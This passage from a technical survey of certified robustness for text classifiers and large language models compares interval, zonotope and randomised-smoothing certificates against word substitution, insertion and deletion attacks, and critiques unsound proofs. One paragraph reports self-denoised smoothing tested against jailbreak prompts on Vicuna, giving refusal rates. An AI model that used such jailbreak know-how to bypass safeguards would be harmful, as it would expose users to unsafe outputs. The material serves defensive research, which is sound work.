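The unconstrained zonotope's bounds are about 70 times tighter than interval bounds at the smallest radius and 36 times looser at the largest. The constraints prevent the bounds from exploding in a two-layer network, but the method still failed in a deeper one.

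That network had four layers with two heads each, read four tokens and represented each token with eight numbers. It classified artificial sequences with 98.8% accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to certify that, for a given head and token, the position receiving the most attention stays the same when all the tokens vary within the ball. They did not certify the network's labels in this experiment. Five sequences gave 40 such queries for each layer. The table gives the percentage certified for the last two layers (2 and 3, counting from 0). The attack column gives the percentage for which neither random sampling nor a gradient-based attack found a change.

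| Layer and radius | Layer by layer | Single linearisation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, 0.005 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Layer 3, 0.005 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Layer 2, 0.01 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Layer 3, 0.01 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

Propagating the zonotope layer by layer certifies five of the 40 queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. The single linearisation avoids the accumulation. It treats all the earlier layers as one function $f$ and approximates it around the original input $x_0$:

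$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives. The number of symbols then no longer grows with depth, and the calculation took 45 seconds instead of 1,040.

However, the percentages in the third column are not proofs. At layer 3 with radius 0.005, the method certified 34 of 40 queries, but the attack broke eight, so at least two certificates must be false. The likely cause is the remainder, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimated from 30 perturbed inputs and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. This cannot rule out a worse input between the samples. They also derive a bound that holds for every input and argue that its existence keeps the method sound, but the experiments did not use it. For this layer and radius, the bound is about 2,000 times larger than the estimate, too large to certify anything. In tests on GPT-2 (124 million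 parameters), a factor of 1.5 had also produced two false certificates, and they raised it to 2.

The collapse of layer-by-layer propagation is evidence about this kind of zonotope, but five inputs to one tiny network are weak evidence of how deep a network DeepT can handle. The experiment also does not directly test whether predicted labels are robust, because a classifier can shift its attention without changing its prediction.

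Zhang, Huang and colleagues did test whether labels change, using BERT-tiny, a two-layer relative of BERT, and 100 SST-2 sentences of eight tokens each. They linearised the whole network at once and report certificates for 98% of sentences at radius 0.0005 and 95% at 0.002, in 0.7 seconds per sentence. The attack left the labels of 99% and 98% of sentences unchanged at those radii. These certificates also depend on a remainder estimated by sampling, so they are not proven. Even a proven certificate at radii of 0.001 to 0.002 would not cover replacing a single word, because those radii are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token.

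## How does randomised smoothing certify large language models against word substitution?

Interval, linear and zonotope bounds loosen as a network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing certifies a vote over altered copies of the text instead of following values through the layers, so a larger network takes more computation to run but doesn't change the proof. Researchers could therefore apply it to BERT in 2020 and to much larger language models by 2023.

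### A vote over altered copies

Let $Z$ be a randomly altered copy of the text $x$, and let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier $f$ gives this copy the label $c$. The smoothed classifier returns the most probable label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = P\big(f(Z) = c\big).$$

The vote is stable because similar texts produce many of the same copies. For example, if each copy hides most of the words in a review, it usually hides the one word that an attacker changed, and the copy is then the same as it would have been without the attack. Suppose one can pair the copies of $x$ with those of an altered text $x'$ so that all but a share $\Delta$ of the pairs are identical. Identical copies get identical labels, so no label's vote share can differ between the two texts by more than $\Delta$. If label $A$ wins on $x$ and $B$ comes second, $A$ also wins on $x'$ whenever

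$$p_A(x) - p_B(x) > 2\Delta.$$

The two shares add up to at most 1, so $p_A(x) > 0.5 + \Delta$ is enough.

This argument uses only the vote shares of $f$ and the recipe for making copies. A developer can therefore certify a model without seeing its weights, even if it is available only through a paid online service. However, the bound must hold for the most fragile classifier with the same vote shares, so it may greatly understate the robustness of the actual one.

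The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base classifier may still change its label after a single substitution, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$, which runs the base classifier many times on each text and takes a vote.

The vote shares are usually estimated from a sample with the Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound is the smallest true share compatible with the observed count at the chosen confidence. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote for a label, its true share is at least about 0.937 at 95% confidence. If 95 of 100 do, the bound is only about 0.898. With $\Delta = 0.427$, the winning label needs a true share above 0.927, so only the larger sample gives a certificate, although the observed share is 0.95 in both.

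A careful procedure picks the likely winning label from a small sample, then bounds that label's share of the votes using a separate, larger sample. Using the same votes for both steps would favour labels that led by chance. If the bound is too low, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate. It can also abstain from predicting a label when the vote is close. With 52 votes against 48, for example, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 76% of the time, so the sample gives no good reason to name a winner.

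The theorem applies to the true vote shares, but a deployed program can only estimate them from samples. The winner's true share on an attacked text may be barely above 0.5, in which case a new sample can produce the wrong winner or an abstention even though the certificate is correct.

### Sampling synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes its copies of the input text by replacing each word with a random member of that word's perturbation list, which includes the word itself. The attacker may substitute any synonym from a separate, usually shorter list.

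Suppose the perturbation list for "good" is {good, fine, nice, great} and the list for "fine" is {good, fine, nice, decent}. The lists share three of their four words. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", three quarters of the copies can be the same as before, so no vote share changes by more than a quarter. For several replaced words the overlaps multiply, because a copy is common to both texts only if every word in it is. Ye and colleagues write $P_w$ for the perturbation list of a word $w$ and $S_w$ for its synonyms, and take the worst overlap for each word:

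$$q_w = \min_{w' \in S_w} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \prod_{i} q_{x_i}.$$

The formula requires a word and its synonyms to have lists of equal length. If the attacker may change only $R$ words, the product runs over the $R$ smallest overlaps. Ye and colleagues also prove that this is the tightest bound possible given only the vote shares of the model's two leading labels.

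The product falls quickly in long texts. Fourteen words with an overlap of 95% each give $\Delta = 0.51$, which is too large for even a unanimous vote to produce a certificate. If every word in a long review can change, the method can certify the review only when almost all the overlaps are complete.

The way the lists are built achieves this for many words. Ye and colleagues group words linked through chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than $K$ members, every word in it gets the whole group as its list, so the overlap is 1 and the smoothed classifier can't distinguish the members. This resembles the shortcut that Jia and colleagues rejected, which gave linked words a common embedding and would have merged "good" with "terrible". SAFER limits this merging by giving each word in a larger group only its $K$ nearest members.

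The choice of $K$ therefore trades accuracy against robustness. The table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB, in per cent.

| $K$ | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |

The classifier is accurate with short lists, but many votes are too close to certify with the available overlap. With very long lists, nearly every correct answer is certified, but the copies no longer resemble the review. Because the method needs only the classifier's predicted labels, Ye and colleagues could also use BERT, which raised certified accuracy to 87.35%.

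Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, call their synonym-based method WordDP. Differential privacy comes from the study of databases, where it limits how much one person's record can affect the published results. A randomised procedure has this property at level $\epsilon$ if changing a record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. When a substituted word plays the part of the record, the winner's probability falls by at most this factor and the runner-up's rises by at most the same factor. The label therefore stays the same if

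$$p_A(x) > e^{2\epsilon}\, p_B(x).$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the winning class needs about 2.7 times the runner-up's share. Wang, Tang and colleagues report higher accuracy than the leading certified method of the time and more than 30 times its efficiency.

### Adding noise to a learned representation

Image researchers usually smooth with Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve added to every pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the vote then stays the same within an $\ell_2$ distance of

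$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With two labels this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A vote of 90% gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$, and 99% gives $2.33\sigma$. No larger radius is possible from the vote shares alone.

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, add it to a learned representation of the text. In their method, CISS, a shallow convolutional encoder $s$ turns the text into a vector, and a larger network built around BERT classifies the vector after the noise is added.

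The radius $R$ is then a distance between encoder outputs, and it has no meaning for words until one knows how far a substitution can move the output. Zhao and colleagues compute this with interval bounds. If coordinate $i$ of the output lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ over all permitted substitutions, the output moves by at most

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\sum_i \max\big(u_i - s_i(x),\; s_i(x) - l_i\big)^2}.$$

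The program issues a certificate if $\hat R \le R$. Suppose the output has 100 coordinates and $\sigma = 1$. If substitutions can move each coordinate by 0.1, $\hat R$ is 1 and the winning class needs 84.1% of the vote for a certificate. If they can move each by 0.2, $\hat R$ is 2 and the class needs 97.7%.

The guarantee covers any number of word substitutions, but only those in the table used to compute the interval bounds. It combines an interval certificate for the encoder with a smoothing certificate for everything after it. The intervals stay fairly tight because the encoder is shallow, and the smoothing certificate uses only the deep network's votes. The method as a whole is not black-box, however, because it requires special training and access to the encoder's weights.

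Training adds a penalty of $\max(0, \hat R - R + m)$, where $m$ is a safety margin, so the encoder learns to place permitted variants close together. The encoder also adapts to the noise, and certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 4. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise causally, as removing features such as jargon that correlate with a label but don't determine it. The certificate doesn't depend on this interpretation. They also tested attacks that rearrange sentences, but did not prove robustness against them.

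### Hiding words

Synonym-based certificates fail if the attacker uses a word missing from the synonym list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which needs no such list. The method replaces randomly chosen words with a neutral marker and classifies the resulting text. It adapts Levine and Feizi's (2019) idea of removing random pixels from images, described in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. The certificate covers the any-$k$-words set, so it holds even if the attacker replaces up to $k$ words with any other words or misspellings.

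Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy leaves $k$ of them visible, and the attacker changes $d$. Apply the same random choice of positions to the original and the altered text. If none of the $k$ visible words is among the changed ones, the two copies are identical. The share of copies that can differ is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}.$$

Take 40 words with 4 visible and 5 changed. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 visible words from 40, and 52,360 of them avoid the changed words, so

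$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{52{,}360}{91{,}390} = 0.427.$$

The winning label needs a true vote share above $0.5 + 0.427 = 0.927$. The calculation doesn't depend on which five words the attacker picks or what replaces them. With so few words visible, one could classify all 91,390 copies and get a certificate that holds with certainty.

### Does the correction factor keep the guarantee?

Zeng and colleagues try to lower this threshold. When a changed word is visible, the attacker gains nothing from a copy that was already voting for another label. The winner can lose only the copies that voted for it, so

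$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of votes for $c$ among those copies of the original text that show at least one of the words to be changed. Levine and Feizi's certificate in effect sets $\beta = 1$.

The inequality is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over randomly chosen positions. They find that this average almost equals the ordinary vote share $p_c(x)$, so they use the vote share instead. A certificate then requires roughly $p_c(x)(1 - \Delta) > 0.5$. The table shows the required vote share for 40 words with 4 visible, ignoring sampling error.

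| Changed words | $\Delta$ | Required share with $\beta = 1$ | Required share with $\beta = p_c(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

The replacement is unsound. Suppose a favourable review contains five words of praise. The base classifier votes "positive" whenever at least one of them is visible, which happens in 42.7% of copies, and in another 47.3% where none is visible. The total of 90% exceeds the lowered threshold of 87.3%, so RanMASK's rule certifies the review against any five changes. If an attacker then replaces the five words with insults, and the classifier votes "negative" whenever at least one insult is visible, it votes "positive" on only 47.3% of copies and the label flips.

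In this example, $\beta$ is 1 for the words that matter and lower for most others. Averaging $\beta$ over random positions hides this difference, but an attacker chooses which positions to change. The example is natural for sentiment classification, because a few words often carry the opinion.

The close agreement that Zeng and colleagues observed between $\beta$ and $p_c(x)$ does not support substituting one for the other either, because the average $\beta$ equals $p_c(x)$ for every classifier, including the most fragile. Every choice of four visible words has the same 42.7% chance of including at least one of five randomly chosen positions, so the average vote is the same over the copies that include one as over all copies.

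A sound correction would have to use the largest $\beta$ over all 658,008 ways to choose five words from 40. For any text that might be certified, the vote share alone is consistent with $\beta = 1$, so without further measurements the valid threshold is 0.927.

### What RanMASK certifies

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on randomly masked texts and certified 1,000 test texts per dataset at 95% confidence. They report that over half of the AG News texts are robust to any five changed words, and over half of the SST-2 sentences to any two. The table gives these median radii, in changed words, for several masking rates. The last column shows the largest radius their condition allows when the vote is unanimous, assuming a 40-word text for AG News and a 20-word sentence for SST-2.

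| Dataset and words hidden | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| AG News, 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 1 |
| AG News, 75% | 93.9 | 3 | 2 |
| AG News, 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 6 |
| AG News, 95% | 85.8 | 5 | 11 |
| SST-2, 20% | 92.4 | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2, 50% | 89.3 | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2, 70% | 83.3 | 2 | 1 |
| SST-2, 80% | 81.4 | 2 | 2 |

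Several reported medians are larger than the maximum. When RanMASK hides only 20% of the words, a changed word stays visible in 80% of the copies, which is too many for any vote to certify the prediction. The discrepancy comes from the printed algorithm, which raises $d$ one step at a time until the condition fails, then returns the value at which it failed instead of the last one that passed. The reported radii therefore appear to be one too high, which would make the medians four words on AG News and one on SST-2. Those figures still include the unsound correction factor, so a valid rule could give even lower medians.

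RanMASK also performed well against actual attacks. On AG News, the synonym attack TextFooler reduced an ordinary RoBERTa to 15.8% accuracy, but RanMASK with 90% of words hidden kept 55.1%. Part of this gain comes from counting the copies' votes. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the copies' numerical scores instead, accuracy under the same attack was 42.7%. The attack uses small changes in the scores to guide its search, and the vote count often doesn't change.

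An attacker may have inserted words to which a language model assigns low probability. Hiding these words raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. This variant has no certificate because the hidden positions depend on the words themselves. The original and altered texts therefore no longer share the same random positions, which the proof requires.

### Why noise costs accuracy

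To certify a single arbitrary change, RanMASK must hide each word in more than half of the copies. If a sentence is neutral except for one favourable word, "love", most copies will then contain little evidence of its sentiment. On SST-2, clean accuracy falls from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing between two labels. News topics are easier to classify because many words in an article indicate the same topic, and accuracy on AG News is still 91.1% with 90% hidden.

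This difficulty comes from the perturbation set, so a better proof cannot remove it. If an attacker may replace any word with any other, a certified classifier must give the same answer when "love" becomes "hate". It can be both correct and certified only on texts whose label remains clear when any single word is removed.

Synonym noise causes a different loss. When SAFER uses the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, it connects many unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they added noise to gain robustness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothing in general.

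SAFER and RanMASK both train the base classifier on noisy copies, which reduces the loss. Training a large language model this way takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible when the provider keeps the weights private. Computing the certificate requires only the model's outputs, but getting a useful vote may require access to the weights.

### Letting the language model repair the copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, use the language model itself to repair the masked text before classifying it. They show the model a few examples and prompt it to replace each marker with a suitable word, so "a [hidden], funny film" might become "a stirring, funny film". When most of a copy's words are masked, filling them in could change its meaning, so the method deletes the markers and classifies the remaining words.

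Filling in the masked words before classification does not weaken the masking bound. The model completes each copy without seeing the hidden words, so two identical masked copies still lead to the same answer, or to the same distribution of answers if the model completes them at random. Completion and classification together form a new base classifier, and the proof applies to it unchanged.

The base model was Alpaca, an open language model trained to follow instructions, with no further tuning. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under two attacks that can misspell words, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. All figures are percentages of 200 texts.

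| Method | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0 / 52.0 / 45.0 | 85.0 / 58.5 / 50.5 |
| SAFER | 85.0 / 57.0 / 54.0 | 83.0 / 55.5 / 53.0 |
| RanMASK | 84.0 / 52.5 / 48.0 | 82.0 / 58.0 / 53.0 |
| Self-denoising | 90.0 / 64.5 / 55.5 | 84.0 / 70.0 / 66.0 |

Self-denoising recovers most or all of the clean accuracy that masking loses, and it does best under both attacks. But only 5% of the words were masked in these experiments, which is too few to certify robustness to even one word substitution.

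For the certificates, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the best masking rate for each percentage of words changed. With up to 5% of words changed, they report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because the test used 100 texts and absolute gains would be whole percentage points. An increase from 52 texts to 58 would give the first figure, and an increase from 57 to 72 would give the second.

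The gain on SST-2 has little to do with changed words. A typical SST-2 sentence has about 19 words, and 5% of 19 is less than one word, so the reported certificate covers no changes for most sentences. The comparison therefore mainly measures which method classifies masked sentences better. On AG News, 5% of a 40-word item is two words, so the certificate does cover changes. However, the best masking rate there was 80%, where the method deletes the markers, so the larger gain comes from removing the markers, not from the language model's guesses.

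Both methods also use RanMASK's estimate of $\beta$, so their certificates have the same flaw. Comparing the two is still informative, because the lower threshold helps both.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) present a later version in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, which switches from guessing hidden words to deleting them at a masking rate of 60%. They also test it against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. All the prompts had worked on the undefended model Vicuna. With 30% of words hidden, self-denoising led to a refusal every time for one attack, compared with 86% of the time for RanMASK. For another attack that could adapt to the defence, the figures were 68% and 66%. None of these results is certified. Ji and colleagues name running time as a limitation. Most of it comes from estimating the vote shares,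 which all smoothing methods must do, and guessing the hidden words adds more.

### Synonyms and clustering in CluCERT

*CluCERT* aims to reduce the computation needed for the repair and make the vote more decisive. A language model first shortens the text to a fixed number of important words. The method then hides random words and fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary. Filling them this way is about 6.8 times faster than using a language model. Finally, it groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group.

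The experiments used GPT-3.5 through its online interface, on 2,000 examples per dataset with 1,000 copies each. The datasets included SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems whose "label" is the final number. The table gives the average certified radius in words. All methods used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
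| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of the improvement over self-denoising comes from the synonyms, and clustering adds about a tenth of a word. Clean accuracy on SST-2, measured separately on Vicuna, was also slightly higher than with self-denoising (91.0% compared with 90.4%).

The proof behind these radii has several gaps. Like RanMASK, CluCERT replaces a worst-case factor with the observed vote share. Its appendix justifies this by assuming that the model's vote is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible, an assumption an attacker would try to violate.

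Filling the gaps with synonyms also invalidates the masking bound, which requires copies to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. A dictionary needs the hidden word to suggest synonyms, so the replacement depends on that word. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the gap might contain "fine" in one copy and "poor" in the other. A valid certificate would have to compare the lists of replacements, as SAFER does.

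Clustering also makes the bound invalid. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies form one group and all vote "positive", while the other 400 form a second group and all vote "negative". Counting only the largest group raises the share for "positive" from 60% to 100%. If an attack affects 20% of the copies, the formula gives "positive" a share of at least 80%. But the attack could move 200 copies from the first group to the second, which would then be the largest, and the share for "positive" would fall to zero. *CluCERT* includes a theorem that clustering enlarges the certified radius, but it assumes that clustering raises the winner's share and does not cover a change in which group is largest.

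Finally, the radius applies to changes in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word of the full text could lead the language model to keep different words, so the shortened text might change in many places. The reported radii are therefore better read as a measure of how decisive the votes were than as proven limits on an attacker.

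## Which certificates cover insertions, deletions, reordering and typos?

If a spammer adds one harmless word to the start of a message, the new message lies outside every perturbation set in the previous section, because those sets compare texts position by position.

RanMASK's proof, for example, matches masked copies of the original text with identical masked copies of the altered text. RanMASK replaces each hidden word with a marker, so masking doesn't change a text's length. If an insertion turns a 40-word text into a 41-word one, no masked copy of the first can match a masked copy of the second. The bound on how far the vote can move is then 100%, so the proof can't certify the prediction against that insertion.

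To cover the insertion of one word, the box for position 10 in an interval method would have to enclose the original ninth and tenth words and the new word. If the attacker can insert any word anywhere, every box has to enclose the whole vocabulary.

An embedding ball can in principle contain an insertion, because any edit to a text of fixed length changes its embeddings by some amount. Zhang and colleagues list interval, linear and zonotope verifiers as covering all word-level edits for this reason. But the ball would have to be large. If neighbouring words in a 200-word review are a distance $d$ apart in embedding space, shifting them all by one place moves the review by about $\sqrt{200}\,d$, or $14d$. Replacing one word with another at distance $d$ moves it by only $d$, and the verifiers for deeper transformers often cannot certify even that.

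### Proofs that follow the edits

Deletions are the easiest of these edits for interval methods because they introduce no new words. In 2020 Johannes Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds to certify that a decomposable attention model, which compares the words of two sentences, does not become more confident in its prediction when any subset of words is deleted. A model fails this test if it still predicts "contradiction" but with more confidence after most of a sentence is deleted, even though the label is unchanged.

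Recurrent networks read a text from left to right, which allows a proof to share work between edited versions. ARC, a method from 2021, does this for LSTMs and lets the user define the permitted edits. Take up to three deletions as an example. Let $S_{i,j}$ be a box that encloses every state the network can reach after the first $i$ words of the original with $j$ of them deleted. The network either reads word $i$ or skips it, so

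$$S_{i,j} = \text{box}\big(\text{step}(S_{i-1,j},\, x_i)\ \cup\ S_{i-1,j-1}\big),$$

where "step" is an interval pass through one step of the network. A 200-word review has 1,333,501 ways to delete up to three words, but this scheme needs at most 800 boxes. An insertion adds another route into the union, on which the network reads an extra word from a permitted list. The union has a cost, because each box must enclose states from many different edits and the points between them. The looseness then grows over hundreds of steps, as it does for synonym substitutions.

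Elias Abad Rocamora, Grigorios Chrysos and Volkan Cevher certify character-level convolutional classifiers without tracking states. Their method relies on the network applying the same filter to every short window of text. Suppose the windows are three characters long and the network adds up the filter's outputs over all positions. Inserting a letter in the middle of the text removes the two windows that spanned the insertion point and adds three new ones. The other windows may shift position, but this does not affect the sum. If the filter's output always lies between 0 and $M$, one insertion therefore changes the sum by at most $3M$, however long the text is.

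A Lipschitz constant extends this argument to the whole network. It is a number $L$ such that one edit can change the margin between the top two labels by at most $L$, so $r$ edits cannot change the label if

$$\text{margin}(x) > rL.$$

The Lipschitz approach computes the margin, and therefore the certificate, in one forward pass. Its guarantee covers inserted, missing and wrong letters, which makes it the most direct certificate against typos. Huang and colleagues' interval certificates cover only typos that replace one letter with another. However, *AdaptDel* reports that the Lipschitz approach works only for convolutional networks, and that its accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those of randomised smoothing.

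### A different noise for each operation

Attacks that reorder or delete words considerably reduce the accuracy of unprotected models. Zhang and colleagues cite a reordering attack that lowers accuracy by an average of 18.3% for an LSTM and 15.4% for BERT. In their own tests, an attack that deletes words lowers accuracy by an average of 51.78%.

*Text-CRS* describes each edit as a change to the word embeddings, a change to their order, or both. It pads every text to $n$ places and uses a different kind of noise for each type of edit.

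| Operation | Change to the embeddings | Change to the order | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | a synonym replaces the word | none | random synonyms, closer ones more often |
| Reordering | none | words move | random shuffling |
| Insertion | new words overwrite the last places | the new words move into position | shuffling, plus Gaussian noise on the embeddings |
| Deletion | padding replaces the words | the padding moves to the end | shuffling, plus random replacement by padding |

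For substitutions, the noise follows a staircase. The synonyms of "good" occupy steps according to their similarity to it, with "excellent" near the top and "admirable" further down, and each step down reduces a synonym's probability by a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. The certificate measures an attack by adding up the number of steps that each word moves, and holds up to

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\ -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}.$$

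With vote shares of 90% and 10% and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this radius is 16. An attacker could move 16 words by one step each, or four words by four steps each, without changing the label. The first expression is a rearrangement of WordDP's differential-privacy condition.

The formula assumes that changing a word shifts the staircase-shaped noise distribution along the same line without altering its shape. But the method ranks synonyms by their similarity to the word it is altering. If an attacker changes a word to "excellent", the noisy copies draw on the synonyms of "excellent", ranked by their similarity to it. If that list contains different words from the original word's list, the vote can change by more than the formula allows. SAFER's certificate avoids this problem by measuring how much the two lists overlap.

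For reordering, the method shuffles words at random within groups of $\lambda$ places. It measures an attack by adding up the distances that all the words move, and the certified radius is

$$\lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

For a 200-word text with $\lambda = 200$ and vote shares of 95% and 5%, the radius is 180, which covers 90 swaps of neighbouring words. It doesn't cover moving the first word to the end, which is a distance of 398 because that word moves 199 places and each of the other 199 words moves one. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 200.

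This formula is far too conservative when the noise shuffles the whole text. The original word order has no effect on the distribution of fully shuffled copies, so a text and all its reorderings have exactly the same vote shares. The smoothed classifier is therefore robust to every reordering, whatever the vote shares are. But because it ignores word order, it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

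Full shuffling also makes the movement caused by deletions irrelevant, which settles part of a dispute about insertions and deletions. *CERT-ED* calculates in an appendix that deleting $r$ words from the start of a full-length text produces a total movement of $2r(n - r)$ places. For one word out of 200 this is again 398, and the printed formula never certifies more than 200. *CERT-ED* therefore concludes that the *Text-CRS* certificates cover no arbitrary deletion in texts longer than two tokens. This is correct for the printed formula, but with full shuffling a deletion only turns some words into padding, which the noise already does at random. If the noise replaces each word with probability $p$, deleting $m$ words can move the vote by at most $1 - p^m$, so a useful certificate exists for the same classifier.

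For insertions, the appendix contains a second objection, which still applies with shuffling. An inserted word changes the embeddings by its distance from whatever it overwrites. At Zhang and colleagues' reported settings, the Gaussian certificate covers less than the largest distance between two words in the vocabulary, so it may cover the insertion of some words but not every word an attacker could choose.

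Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This average covers perturbation sets of very different sizes, so it doesn't measure how well the method protects against any one operation.

### Deleting words at random

Randomised deletion uses the same kind of noise for every type of edit. It began in 2023 with RS-Del, a two-label detector for malicious programs. *CERT-ED* adapts it to text and to any number of labels. The method makes copies of a text, deleting each word independently with probability $p$ and closing the gaps. The copies therefore don't show the text's original length or word positions. For example, "a good film" and "a good long film" can both produce "good film".

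Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p^r$ the noise deletes all $r$ of the affected words, and the original and the altered text then give the same copy. The argument used for masking therefore applies with $\Delta = 1 - p^r$, and a label with share $\mu$ keeps its majority as long as

$$\mu - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.99$, this requires $0.9^r > 0.51$. Since $0.9^6 = 0.531$ and $0.9^7 = 0.478$, the certificate covers six substitutions.

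The theorem in *CERT-ED* also uses the runner-up's share $\mu'$ and gives the radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

With two labels, $\mu' = 0.01$ and the fraction is again 0.51, so the radius is still six. With more labels, the theorem can certify more than the simple condition. For example, if the winner has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the theorem certifies two edits and the simple condition none.

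### What each kind of edit costs

Insertions need a slightly different argument because the two texts have different lengths. If an attacker inserts $r$ words, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. The winning class therefore keeps at least $p^r\mu$ of the vote.

Deletions by the attacker are much easier to withstand. The altered text's copies are the same as those copies of the original in which the noise happened to delete the same $r$ words. These make up a share $p^r$ of all copies. In the worst case every vote against the winner, a share of $1 - \mu$, falls among them, so the winner keeps at least

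$$1 - \frac{1 - \mu}{p^r}.$$

The table gives the largest number of edits that each bound allows for two labels, $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.99$.

| Edit | Winner's guaranteed share | Largest number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Replace $r$ words | $\mu - 1 + p^r$ | 6 |
| Insert $r$ words | $p^r\mu$ | 6 |
| Delete $r$ words | $1 - (1-\mu)/p^r$ | 37 |
| Move $r$ words | $\mu - 1 + p^r$ | 6 |

*CERT-ED* lists the larger radius under insertions instead of deletions because it counts edits in the other direction, from the text the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered, back to the possible originals. If the attacker could only insert words, the original must be the received text with words removed. The certificate then guarantees that the original would have received the same label, even if the attacker had inserted 37 words.

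The last row follows from the theorem for combined edits. A move uses up no more of the certificate than a substitution, however far the word moves, because the noisy copies of both texts are identical whenever the noise deletes the moved word from each. The headline radius doesn't reflect this because edit distance counts a move as two edits, so a radius of six seems to allow only three moves. Reordering many words still quickly exceeds what the certificate covers, whereas full shuffling is unaffected by reordering.

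The number of edits in a typo depends on what counts as a token. *CERT-ED* splits texts at spaces in its experiments, so a misspelt word is one substitution, no matter how many of its letters are wrong. Turning "movie" into "mo vie" with a misplaced space counts as two edits, because it replaces one word and inserts another. The theorem also holds if the tokens are single characters, but the noise must then delete most of the letters. At a deletion rate of 90%, "terrible" typically keeps one letter or none, which gives a classifier very little information.

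### The radii in practice

*CERT-ED* used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on texts with randomly deleted words as the base classifier in its experiments. Each certificate used 4,000 copies of the text at 95% confidence. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by the median certified radius in words. Its second column gives the largest radius possible when all the sampled votes agree. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and SatNews contains genuine and satirical news articles.

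| Words deleted | Largest possible | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.8 / 0 | 94.3 / 0 | 98.2 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3 / 2 | 89.6 / 1 | 97.8 / 3 | 95.6 / 2 |
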